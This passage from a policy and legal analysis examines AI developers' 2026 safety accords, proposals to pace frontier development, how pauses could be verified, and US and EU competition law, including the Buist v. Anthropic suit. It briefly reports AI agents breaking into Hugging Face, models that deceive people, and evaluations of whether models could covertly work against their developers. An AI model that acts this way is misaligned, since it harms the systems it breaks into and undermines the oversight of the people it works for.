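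The signatories can also benefit before any auditor starts work. In a post that appears in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that the accord should give people more confidence in the labs' technology. Four of the six signatories had recently reported break-ins by their models. In that respect they resemble the dirtier firms in Responsible Care, but the comparison has the same weakness as King and Lenox's data, because a company that tests more and looks harder for accidents will have more of them to report.

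The Paris call for AI safety and security, which the French presidency announced on 9 November 2026, is broader. BetaKit reports that the companies promised to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut down systems that go wrong. They also agreed to develop and follow common technical standards. According to Libnanews (2026), non-sensitive test results would go into a public directory, but the French announcement gave no timetable or penalties.

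BetaKit reports that ten companies and six countries signed the call, while Libnanews puts the number of companies at seven. OpenAI and Anthropic signed, but Google, Meta, and the US and Chinese governments had not. The call remains open to new signatories.

The Dumfries House Principles of 4 December require even less. If a bank's AI agent damaged a customer's computer, for example, the principle of shared responsibility wouldn't determine how much the bank and the developer should each pay. Demis Hassabis, co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, backs the principles, according to The National. Executives from several other companies attended the launch reception, but this didn't commit their companies to anything.

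| Text | Companies | Most specific demand | Deadline | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | 16 by July 2024 | Test models before release | None | No monitoring mechanism |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | 16 at launch | Publish a framework; stop if risks stay too high | February 2025 for the framework | The public can read the framework |
| White House accord, 2026 | 6 | Hire an outside auditor and report to a board committee | 31 December 2026 to 31 January 2027 | Auditor; no common test method |
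| Paris call, 2026 | 7 or 10 | Allow some independent tests; shut down failing systems | None announced | Some independent testing |
| Dumfries House Principles, 2026 | Executives from at least 6 at the launch | Share responsibility for foreseeable harms | None | None |

A text with more signatories isn't always weaker. The Seoul commitments had 16 signatories and included a condition for stopping work, which the accord, with six signatories, lacks. The 16 companies could agree to this condition because each decided when it applied. More generally, companies seem willing to sign ambitious texts as long as they control the details that determine how burdensome compliance is.

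### The case for broad bodies

Broad membership can improve safety even when a body's rules are modest. A small agreement with strict rules tends to attract firms that were already careful and may gain little from more testing. If a careful developer runs ten extra tests, it might find one new fault, whereas a careless developer's first ten tests might find several. A body with modest rules can recruit careless developers that might never join one that starts with strict rules.

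Weak rules can also become stricter. By 2000, the chemical industries of 45 countries had adopted versions of Responsible Care, according to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop. In 2002, an industry representative told the Duke Chronicle, in *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, that the US programme had replaced its old codes and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification. Basta also describes compliance and auditing as mandatory in the later programme.

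These changes took as long as 13 years, and an audit requirement doesn't guarantee lower emissions. The changes also followed outside criticism. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King writes that, according to a federal report, his research with Lenox helped improve the programme. That research was possible because US factories had to report their emissions to a public database. AI developers don't file a comparable record of accidents and near misses. The Paris call's directory of test results could become a partial substitute if companies used the same tests and published bad results as well as good ones.

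The White House accord allows for a similar development: "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". A federal task force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities around the start of February 2027, just after the accord's last deadline.

But a weak agreement can also delay stronger rules. Lenox describes self-regulation as a way for industries to forestall government regulation, and the chemical association gave this as one of its reasons for creating Responsible Care. Politicians who believe auditors are already watching AI developers may see less need for a law. Whether the accord leads to stricter rules or replaces them will depend partly on whether anyone outside the companies can see the auditors' findings.

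### Conditions for an effective body

INPO combined breadth with demanding inspections, so the two are compatible. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, a US commission considered whether the oil industry could copy INPO. According to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety*, the commission thought that in both industries a company's reputation, and perhaps its survival, depends on the industry's worst performers. It also thought that companies in both industries need government permission to operate and have more technical expertise than any government body.

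Together with the evidence from the chemical industry, this suggests that an AI industry body is most likely to raise standards under these conditions:

- Members suffer when another member fails. AI developers only partly meet this condition, because they may also gain customers from a rival's accident.
- A careful member doesn't lose much business to a careless one. Regulation gave nuclear operators some protection from this. AI developers compete directly, so they have more reason to ask for weak rules.
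- Independent inspectors measure results. It is more useful to know whether a model can escape from its test environment than whether the company has a policy on containment.
- The body expels members that break the rules, and expulsion costs them something, such as access to warnings or a label that customers value.
- An outside authority can stop a member's work. In the United States, no regulator licenses frontier models in the way that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses reactors.

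The last condition is the hardest to meet without legislation, but insurers could apply some of the pressure. An AI developer's insurer could ask for every report from the auditor the developer hires under the White House accord, just as Peach Bottom's insurer asked for every INPO report. If a bad report raised the developer's premium, the developer would have a reason to fix the problem before an accident. This would work less well for companies rich enough to bear most losses themselves, and would do little about a catastrophe too large for any insurer to cover.

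## Agreements to slow development

A pacing agreement commits developers to slow, delay or pause the development or release of more capable models. Pace is the hardest subject for developers to agree on, because slowing down puts a developer at a disadvantage that others can exploit. If a firm stops training for two months, every developer outside the agreement has two months to catch up or pull further ahead.

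Developers outside an agreement to slow development can free-ride on it, as they can on other safety work, and they can also take the members' customers. Members therefore have more to gain by leaving such an agreement than by leaving one to run extra safety tests.

Developers that slowed down on their own in 2026 described the competitive sacrifice as large. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, OpenAI writes that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost". *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on the same day Amodei called a six-week delay at Anthropic "very substantial" because leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Neither company quantified the competitive disadvantage, and both had a reason to emphasise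 it because they were asking for standards that would also bind their rivals.

### Four ways to promise restraint

A developer can promise to give way to a rival without asking for anything in return. In its Charter, for example, OpenAI promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-minded rival. A typical trigger, according to the Charter, would be a better-than-even chance that the rival will succeed within two years. OpenAI would work out the details in case-by-case agreements.

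OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival was careful enough and close enough to success for the promise to apply. If OpenAI were level with Anthropic, it could reasonably believe that it would succeed first, and continue competing. Keeping the promise also wouldn't slow the leading project, which would gain OpenAI's help. But it would leave one fewer competitor, and in the race model, having fewer teams usually increases safety.

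The clause was still in the Charter when Felstead quoted it in 2025. OpenAI addresses the same worry differently in its November 2026 essay, arguing that developers must keep competing while they agree on common standards, and making no offer to help a rival that gets ahead.

A developer can also make its promise depend on its rivals' progress. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out safeguards the company must introduce as its models become more capable. The company originally pledged to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place, but it dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

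This condition protects Anthropic from stopping while a rival overtakes it. But it makes the promise weakest in a close race, when firms are most tempted to cut corners. If two evenly matched firms both made this promise, neither would have a lead, so neither would pause. They would do better to promise "I will pause if you do", although each might then wait for the other to go first.

With matched pledges, one firm announces a step and others announce that they will do the same. The firms don't have to negotiate a text, so they can move within hours, but they may mean different things by the same words and have no agreed way to settle the difference. Matching works better for steps that a firm can take alone without falling far behind, such as letting in outside evaluators, than for a long delay, because the firm that delays first falls behind until the others follow.

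Finally, developers can sign a formal agreement. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme for this in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), which Felstead cites in his own list of forms of cooperation. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses certain work and notifies the others, which pause related work too. They study the danger and add safeguards, and they resume only once the safeguards are good enough. Alaga and Schuett describe four versions:

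- Voluntary pausing: developers stop only because of public pressure.
- A pausing agreement: developers agree in advance on the conditions under which they will all stop.
- A shared auditor: one auditor tests the models of several developers, and all of them pause if any model fails.
- A legal requirement: the law obliges developers to run the tests and to pause if they find dangerous capabilities.

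Under a pausing agreement, a firm whose model fails a safety test doesn't fall behind the other members, because they stop too. But this means firms whose models passed must stop because of someone else's failure, and a firm that runs its own tests may be tempted to choose easy ones. With a shared auditor, firms don't choose their own tests. Only the law can bind firms that don't want to take part, and only in the countries where it applies.

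By early December 2026, no frontier developers had announced a formal pacing agreement, though consumers had sued over an alleged one. The proposals of 30 November match two of the four versions. OpenAI wants developers to agree on capability thresholds and to show that they have sufficient safeguards before crossing each one. Amodei wants a law that would let regulators block the training or release of a model that poses an unacceptable risk.

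### The calls for a slowdown in 2026

Employees of AI companies raised the subject of slowing development in an open letter in July. Chief executives began debating it publicly on 12 September, when Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must improve their models' capabilities more slowly. One reason he gave was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The other was the break-in at Hugging Face, which had convinced him that a more capable group of agents, behaving just as badly, could do catastrophic damage within 6 to 12 months.

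Amodei thought that calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense, because researchers couldn't learn much about dangerous behaviour from the weak models of the time. Current models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so he expects safety researchers to make much better use of extra time. He estimates that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

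1. Embedded evaluators: every frontier developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, so they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed to this step at once.
2. Coordination among democracies: developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
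3. Global coordination: democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as both sides can verify compliance.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed the same day and promised to let in evaluators on similar terms. Elon Musk, who leads xAI, wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk later qualified this heavily, saying that research was unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new capabilities from release. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. None of the three accepted a limit on how fast his company could develop its models.

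Mark Zuckerberg opposed the idea. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan account, he told developers to police themselves without anyone's permission or a cartel. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips used to train AI models, also opposed a slowdown, as did President Trump, who said that "whoever wins AI wins". Alberto reports that China's Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance.

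Karpf (2026) raises a different objection in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*. He agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but he doesn't want the industry to regulate itself, least of all under the guidance of Anthropic, the company he thinks is winning. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and a slowdown that kept every firm in its current position would benefit a leader. Amodei's proposal partly answers this objection, since he asked governments to require other developers to let in evaluators. The objection applies more strongly to the limits on pace, which he first suggested companies work out together with government support.

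Three days after the essay, OpenAI disclosed its talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind. According to Asianet Newsable, Bloomberg reported that the talks seemed to concern cooperation on safety rather than a wider agreement to slow down.

### What the developers did next

Anthropic and OpenAI have since embedded outside evaluators or signed contracts to do so. The first evaluator Anthropic named was Accenture, a consulting firm, according to Tom's Guide. Accenture already ran a joint business group with Anthropic, and some evaluators have argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

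In October, Anthropic gave six METR researchers work laptops, office space and internal tools roughly comparable to what its own risk teams have. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic gave up the right to block METR's publications. Anthropic can ask METR to remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data and details of a model's architecture, and METR can tell readers whether it thinks a removal was justified.

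OpenAI signed its contracts with four evaluators on 16 November. One of them, Apollo Research, is to send a team of six for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but can't ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

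In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the contracts but argues that they fall short of Altman's pledge because each evaluator gets only the access that OpenAI thinks its task needs. In a later post, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi extends the criticism to the labs in general and suggests a reason: even a well-meaning company has intellectual property to protect.

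Most of this work doesn't measure the pace of development. Apollo is to assess whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice, but it could answer both questions without finding out whether OpenAI had slowed down.

Developers' record on slowing down is mixed. Ten days after Amodei's September essay, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI unveiled GPT-6 Sol minutes later. "We called for pacing, not pausing," Anthropic's Dianne Penn told CNBC, according to Freedom Bunker. OpenAI later said it paused some of its training that month without knowing whether other developers followed comparable standards. It had evidently not learned this from several weeks of talks with two of them.

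Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026) set out principles for a law and described what Anthropic had done voluntarily. Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, from November to January. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it got better at detecting misuse. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model to make future models more capable. Amodei recommended a longer wait, 60 to 90 days, for the law (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*).

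The delay was real, but Anthropic had already disclosed part of it in late October. Freedom Bunker reports that the company's share prospectus described a postponement of more than a month to protect its model from theft. Amodei presents the company's measures as experiments, not permanent commitments, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, so Anthropic could end them without breaking a promise.

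| Subject | Position in September 2026 | Situation by early December |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators with employee-like access | Anthropic and OpenAI promised it | Six METR researchers at Anthropic; contracts with four evaluators at OpenAI, with access depending on the task |
| Common limits on pace | Amodei proposed them; Altman, Musk and Hassabis backed pacing in general | Developers had announced no limits |
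| Coordination with China | Amodei proposed it | The White House had taken steps towards a hotline for reporting incidents |
| Slower development within a company | No company promised a particular delay | OpenAI had paused some training; Anthropic had delayed pretraining by at least six weeks |

### How long the leaders can pause

Suppose the leading developers pause development together for p months while the best outsider continues at its usual speed. If the outsider starts L months behind, the leaders have a lead of L − p months when they resume. They stay ahead only if p is less than L.

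Estimates of L vary. Epoch AI, a research group, found in May 2026 that open models, which anyone can download, were about four months behind the best models. In July, the UK AI Security Institute put two Chinese models four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. Amodei writes that US developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. The gap can be much smaller on a single measure. According to Freedom Bunker, a model that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI published on 4 November came within 0.6 points of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one index.

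Leaks and faster work by the outsider shorten the possible pause. If the outsider copies or steals work that would have taken it k months, and then progresses s times as fast as usual, the leaders stay ahead only while

p < (L − k)/s

The last column of this table assumes that one month's work leaks and that the outsider speeds up by 50%, perhaps because it sees a chance to win.

| Best outsider | Lead in months | Longest pause without leaks | Longest pause with a leak and a faster outsider |
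|---|---|---|---|
| A leading US developer, close behind (assumed) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A leading US developer, further behind (assumed) | 3 | 3 | 1.3 |
| Open models (Epoch AI) | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Two Chinese models, cyber tasks (UK AI Security Institute) | 4–7 | 4–7 | 2–4 |
| Chinese models (Amodei's upper range) | 6–12 | 6–12 | 3.3–7.3 |

The top rows show why two leading firms could pause only very briefly without losing their lead if a third stayed out. If OpenAI and Anthropic paused without Google, their strongest competitor outside the agreement would be Google rather than a Chinese developer. With a one-month lead over Google, they would lose first place before a six-week pause ended, and with a three-month lead, the same pause would use up almost half of it. If Google were already ahead, they would have no lead when the pause began.

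Leads among these companies don't last long. On 9 November, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, its most powerful models yet. Nine days later, Google released Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth frontier model since mid-October, and claimed first place for it on an index of coding agents. First place on that index is little evidence of other skills, but Google clearly hadn't stopped for the other two. Constantin reports that, the day before Amodei's sequel came out, Google credited self-improvement for Gemini's progress.

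Slowing development creates no more delay than pausing it. If leaders with a four-month lead work at half speed, a developer outside the agreement catches up after eight months. The leaders make four months of progress in that time, so their next advances come four months late, as they would after a four-month pause.

Amodei hoped for an extra year or two, which is more than most of these leads allow. He therefore wants to lengthen the lead. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he supports restrictions on sending advanced chips to China and stronger protection against distillation and model theft. These measures would raise L and lower k. They could also make China less willing to take part in his third step, since its state media already saw the proposal as a way to hold the country back.

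Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls Anthropic's 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He optimistically supposes that six more generations of Claude would pass before AI became dangerously capable. Six 14-day waits would total 12 weeks, while six waits of the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants in law would total roughly 12 to 18 months, close to his goal. But developers could continue the work with people and older models, so each day of waiting would delay their progress by less than a day.

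The leaders may have more time than the table suggests. An outsider that relies on copying their models would slow down if they stopped releasing new ones. If its speed halved, a four-month lead would last eight months. The lead may also be longer than estimated, because the estimates come largely from released models, and Freedom Bunker reports that Anthropic and OpenAI hold far more capable ones that they consider too dangerous to release. A developer that fears a catastrophe enough might accept losing first place, but the pause would backfire if a less careful outsider took the lead.

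### What each side would have to verify

Some promises are much easier to check than others. A pause in releases, which Musk thought possible, is mostly visible from outside because customers notice when a new model goes on sale. A model that a company offers only to a few selected clients is harder to spot.

To check a pause in training, a developer would need to know what its rival was running in every large data centre, including rented ones. It would also have to tell whether a run described as safety research was really the start of the rival's next model. Anthropic's 14-day wait would be hard to check for the same reason. It exempts safety work, so an inspector would have to see what staff used the new model for, not just whether they used it.

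For an agreement based on capability thresholds, developers would need a common measure. OpenAI proposes perplexity, together with other tests. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts the next word of a text. If the model gives the N correct words probabilities p₁ to p_N, its perplexity is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

A model that gives every correct word a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8. A better model that gives each one a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4.

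Two firms can compare their perplexity figures only if they use the same text and split it into words or parts of words in the same way. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted that comparing developers this way is hard. He also said that perplexity misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, so a developer could stay within a perplexity limit and still make its model more capable. Outsiders can't check OpenAI's published figures, which come from its internal code. OpenAI hasn't said who would verify compliance or what would happen to a developer that exceeded the limits.

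Two firms could probably verify a pause in releases without outside help. To verify a pause in training, they would have to let each other's staff inspect their data centres, code and records of experiments, which contain their most valuable secrets. They would also learn exactly how far ahead or behind they were, which can make competitors less careful. If they relied on each other's word instead, cheating could go unnoticed for months. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a delay of that kind can end restraint.

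A third party could avoid both problems. METR's first findings on Anthropic show that an embedded evaluator can measure the pace of development. In November, METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It estimated that AI doing AI research might account for 80% of the increase. But according to Freedom Bunker, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative. A rival couldn't check METR's reasoning, so it would have to trust METR's judgement.

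The evaluators also need enough people. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," the security consultant Jacob Krell said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects the METR team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents. His criticism applies less to verifying a simple pause, because checking whether a company has started one particular training run would be a much smaller job than assessing all its risks.

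Evaluators depend on employees who feel free to talk to them. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a repost of a CNBC report, says two of them believed they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. One of the two wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak up, which would make it harder for an evaluator to learn about a hidden training run.

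METR has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so the two companies could use it as the shared auditor that Alaga and Schuett describe. They would have to agree on what counts as a pause, give METR access to their training schedules and let it report a breach to the other company within days. Google would need to accept the same terms, because otherwise it could overtake them during a pause, even if METR confirmed that both had stopped.

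## What competition law allows

Competition law restricts agreements between rivals, and courts are especially strict about agreements to hold back products. If OpenAI and Anthropic asked METR to oversee a joint pause, they might face a legal challenge as well as fall behind Google. Most other cooperation on safety is probably legal, but developers often can't be sure in advance.

### Section 1 of the Sherman Act

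The main US rule is section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which outlaws every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Taken literally, this would ban most business contracts, so courts apply it only to unreasonable restraints. A plaintiff has to show that at least two separate firms made an agreement that unreasonably restrained competition.

An informal understanding counts as an agreement under section 1 of the Sherman Act, and in a criminal case the agreement is itself the offence, even if the firms never carry it out. But a firm that acts alone doesn't break section 1. If Anthropic delays a model because it fears theft, and Google then delays one because it feels less pressure to hurry, they have not agreed on anything. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that plaintiffs can't sue over parallel behaviour alone and must allege facts that suggest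 an agreement.

Courts then use one of two main tests. Under the first, some agreements are unlawful "per se", meaning the court doesn't ask whether they did any harm or whether the firms had good reasons for them. Per se violations usually include agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output.

Courts weigh most other agreements case by case, under the "rule of reason". The plaintiff must first show that the agreement harms competition. The firms can answer that it also helps competition, for example by making a better product possible. The plaintiff can then try to show that the firms could have achieved the same benefit with a milder restriction. Courts also use a shortened version of this test for agreements that look harmful at first glance.

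The Department of Justice, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general all enforce US antitrust law. But customers and competitors bring most of the cases, and they can win three times their losses. Developers therefore can't rely on government leniency to protect them from lawsuits.

### Why safety alone is no defence

The National Society of Professional Engineers' code of ethics barred members from discussing fees until a client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that engineers who competed on price would do cheaper, worse work, which could endanger the public. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected this defence without deciding whether the danger was real. The Court reasoned that Congress had already chosen competition, and that an exception for dangerous products would come close to repealing antitrust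 law.

The ruling is a serious problem for a pacing agreement. Developers who argue that they must compete less because competition is making AI too dangerous are making almost the same argument as the engineers. They would do better to argue that their cooperation improves competition. Customers who can compare two models' safety can choose between them more easily, and a firm that learns how to fix a flaw has a better product to sell.

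Courts also give more leeway to a restriction that supports a useful joint project. Under the proposed testing contract of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic would have promised not to keep each other's data. That promise would have limited how each company could use what it learned, but without it they might not have opened their models to each other. For the same reason, courts might allow two developers to agree not to release their models until a two-week joint test had finished. A six-month delay for the same test would be much harder to defend.

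### Applying the tests to AI developers

Felstead thinks that cross-testing, incident sharing and joint models are unlikely to raise serious concerns, and that courts would probably uphold them under the rule of reason. He is much more worried about pauses. The table shows how the tests apply to the main forms of cooperation.

| Conduct | Agreement between rivals? | Likely treatment | Main legal risk |
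|---|---|---|---|
| One developer publishes its own test results | No | Outside section 1 | Little, unless the results signal future plans to rivals |
| Two developers test each other's models | Yes | Case by case | Unreleased models can reveal launch plans |
| Developers share jailbreaks and signs of attacks | Yes | Case by case | They may also decide together whom to refuse as a customer |
| Developers adopt common safety standards | Yes | Case by case | The standard may limit how far members can improve |
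| One developer pauses alone | No | Outside section 1 | Little |
| A shared auditor's findings make several developers pause | Yes | Uncertain | One firm's failed test stops another firm's product |
| Developers agree to delay releases together | Yes | Probably unlawful in itself | It limits output |
| Developers pause because a law requires it | No | Lawful | None under section 1 |

The shared auditor is the hardest case to judge. Felstead suggests comparing it to a sports league. In a 1984 case about televised college football, the Supreme Court applied the rule of reason to an output limit because teams can't offer a competition without agreeing on some rules. An independent auditor with objective tests could help developers make a similar argument. But the argument is weaker for AI developers because, unlike football teams, each can release its product without its rivals' help.

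OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a rival that gets close to artificial general intelligence, and to help it instead, is legally odd. If OpenAI only stopped competing, it would be acting alone. But Felstead points out that the rival would presumably have to accept the help, and the two companies would then have an agreement under which OpenAI leaves the market.

Good intentions don't make an agreement on prices legal. If two developers promised not to undercut each other so that both could afford safety research, a court could find the agreement illegal without considering the research. The same would apply if they agreed that one would serve businesses and the other consumers to avoid duplicating safety work.

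Developers may also break competition law through the information they reveal while working together on safety. A tester with early access to a rival's model may learn when the rival plans to release it and how good it will be. If both firms then slow their work because they know neither is about to launch, customers lose some of the benefit of competition. A safety team can reduce this risk by not sharing its findings with the colleagues who set prices and release dates.

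### What happened to the car makers

Car makers have faced competition cases over pollution technology, which, like AI safety, benefits the public more than the individual buyer. In January 1969, the US Department of Justice sued the Automobile Manufacturers Association and the four big American car companies, accusing them of conspiring since 1953 to slow the development and installation of pollution controls. The companies had agreed to share their patents on the equipment without charge, which gave each of them less reason to invent something first. They settled later that year without admitting guilt. The consent decree, a court order they accepted, barred them from agreeing to hold back the technology.

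In July 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for a cartel that involved no price fixing. Daimler also took part but was not fined because it had told the Commission about the cartel. The companies had held technical meetings about a system that cleans diesel exhaust by injecting a fluid called AdBlue. They agreed on tank sizes and how far a car could drive before a refill, which removed uncertainty about whether a rival would clean its exhaust better than the law required.

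The Commission had no concerns about the three companies' work on a common design for the filler neck, through which drivers refill the tank. A standard filler neck makes the fluid easier to use but doesn't limit how clean a car can be. AI developers could apply the same distinction to their standards. A common format for reporting test results is similar to the filler neck design, while an agreement that nobody will run more than 20 days of tests is similar to the companies' agreement about the tank.

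In a third case, Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen agreed with California in 2019 to meet stricter emission limits than the federal government was planning. The Department of Justice investigated whether the four had broken competition law and closed the inquiry in early 2020 without taking action. Unlike the other two, this deal promised cleaner cars and had a state government as a party. But a closed inquiry doesn't set a precedent, and another administration could view a similar deal differently.

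These cases suggest that agreements setting a minimum level of safety effort carry much less legal risk than agreements setting a maximum. A pacing agreement doesn't fit clearly into either category, because it is meant to increase safety by giving customers less of what they pay for, at least for a while.

The European rule, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, also bans agreements that restrict competition, but it exempts agreements that meet four conditions. They must improve products or promote progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, restrict nothing more than necessary, and leave real competition in place. A separate regulation exempts many research agreements between competitors with a combined market share of up to 25%. Its preamble, which Felstead quotes, favours partners that contribute "complementary skills, assets or activities". Two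 developers with different testing methods could fit that description, though the largest developers may have too much of the market to qualify.

### Are two firms safer than an industry body?

Neither bilateral nor industry-wide coordination is automatically safer legally. Two firms are enough for an illegal agreement, and a large association's rules can also be one, as in the engineers' case. The American car companies acted through an industry association and the German ones through a small group, and both faced antitrust action.

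An agreement between two developers has an advantage over an industry-wide one when a court weighs its effects on the market, because more competitors remain outside it. From 2000 to 2024, US enforcement guidelines contained a "safety zone" for joint research, under which the agencies would normally leave a venture alone if at least three other independent research efforts could take its place. Among six comparable developers, a venture between two or three would qualify, but one that included all six would not, because no others would remain. Felstead doubts that this zone would have helped frontier developers much. If only Google could match OpenAI and Anthropic, even a venture between those two would fall outside it.

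An industry body can control what its members learn about each other better than firms that deal directly can. Its staff can tell members about a jailbreak without revealing the release date of the affected model, and its lawyers can sit in on meetings. Two safety researchers on the phone have to remember for themselves what they can't discuss. A court can also examine the body's written procedures rather than rely only on the firms' assurances.

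Members can misuse a standards body's procedures. In 1980, makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring recruited 230 people to join a fire protection association and vote against approving plastic pipes. The association narrowly rejected the plastic pipes. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court refused to give the steel company behind this immunity from competition law. An AI standards body would have a similar problem if developers used it to approve only the kind of safety test they already ran.

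An industry body with good procedures is the better choice for sharing information about threats and setting standards. Two firms have a stronger case than an industry body for joint research that only a few firms could do. The number of firms matters much less for a joint delay, because a court that considers the delay unlawful in itself won't look at how many competitors didn't join.

### Buist v. Anthropic

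Four consumers filed the first lawsuit over pacing, *Buist v. Anthropic*, on 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's September essay. They sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's company, also called xAI) in a federal court in northern California. According to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, the plaintiffs pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. They are asking for triple damages and an order to stop the alleged slowdown.

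Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the plaintiffs' case rests on public statements and press reports, not leaked emails or secret witnesses. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance, so on their account the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They don't claim that the companies' safety concerns are fake. They argue that competitors can't "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", which is close to the Supreme Court's argument in the engineers' case.

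The plaintiffs also cite the companies' own statements about the law as evidence. Amodei had written that the government could help by issuing "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Two days later, Altman said OpenAI didn't intend to wait for an exemption or new legislation. The day after that, Lehane disclosed OpenAI's talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The plaintiffs argue that Amodei's request shows that the companies knew they were coordinating, and that going ahead without a waiver shows that they meant to coordinate.

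This part of the argument is weaker than it looks, because a company can ask for legal certainty about something that is already legal. If courts punished firms for asking, fewer would ask. Since 1961, the Supreme Court has also protected competitors that jointly ask the government for a law, even one that would reduce competition. Amodei's essay was partly such a request.

The bigger problem is that it's unclear what the companies agreed to. The other executives backed pacing in general, but none of them accepted a limit on his company's speed. Altman's promise to let in outside evaluators doesn't by itself slow anything down. The case against Musk's company, SpaceXAI, looks especially weak because it wasn't part of the talks that Lehane described.

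Four days after the filing, Anthropic and OpenAI unveiled new models within minutes of each other. This also weakens the plaintiffs' case, because it makes it harder to believe that the companies had agreed to slow down. It isn't a complete defence, since an illegal agreement is still illegal if the firms break it.

To win damages, the plaintiffs also have to show that they lost money. They argue that slower development makes a subscription less valuable. A subscriber would need to show which improvements would have arrived sooner without the agreement, and what they were worth. The lawsuit came only six days after the essay. OpenAI also had its own reason to pause some of its training, because its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The plaintiffs might find it easier to get an order against a future slowdown, because they would need to show only a threatened loss.

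The potential cost could still make developers cautious. Suppose a court found that a slowdown had cost 10 million subscribers $6 each. The $60 million loss would be tripled to $180 million in damages, and the plaintiffs could collect the full amount from any one of the companies. If the case survived an early motion to dismiss, the plaintiffs could demand internal documents about the talks that Lehane mentioned. Those documents might contain an agreement that doesn't appear in the public statements, or show that the companies never had one.

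*AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) covered the case on 21 September, three days after it was filed, when no judge had ruled on whether the plaintiffs' allegations were enough.

The companies could be at risk even without an agreement, because the FTC can use a separate law, section 5 of the FTC Act, against a firm that invites a competitor to collude. In 2006, it brought such a case against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper advertising inserts, which had used a call with stock analysts to describe its terms for ending a price war. The FTC did not need to show that Valassis's rival had accepted. An essay that proposes safety standards and asks for government help is very different from an offer to raise prices, but a chief executive who publicly offered to hold back a model until a specific date if his rivals did the same would come much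 closer to one.

### Do developers need a waiver?

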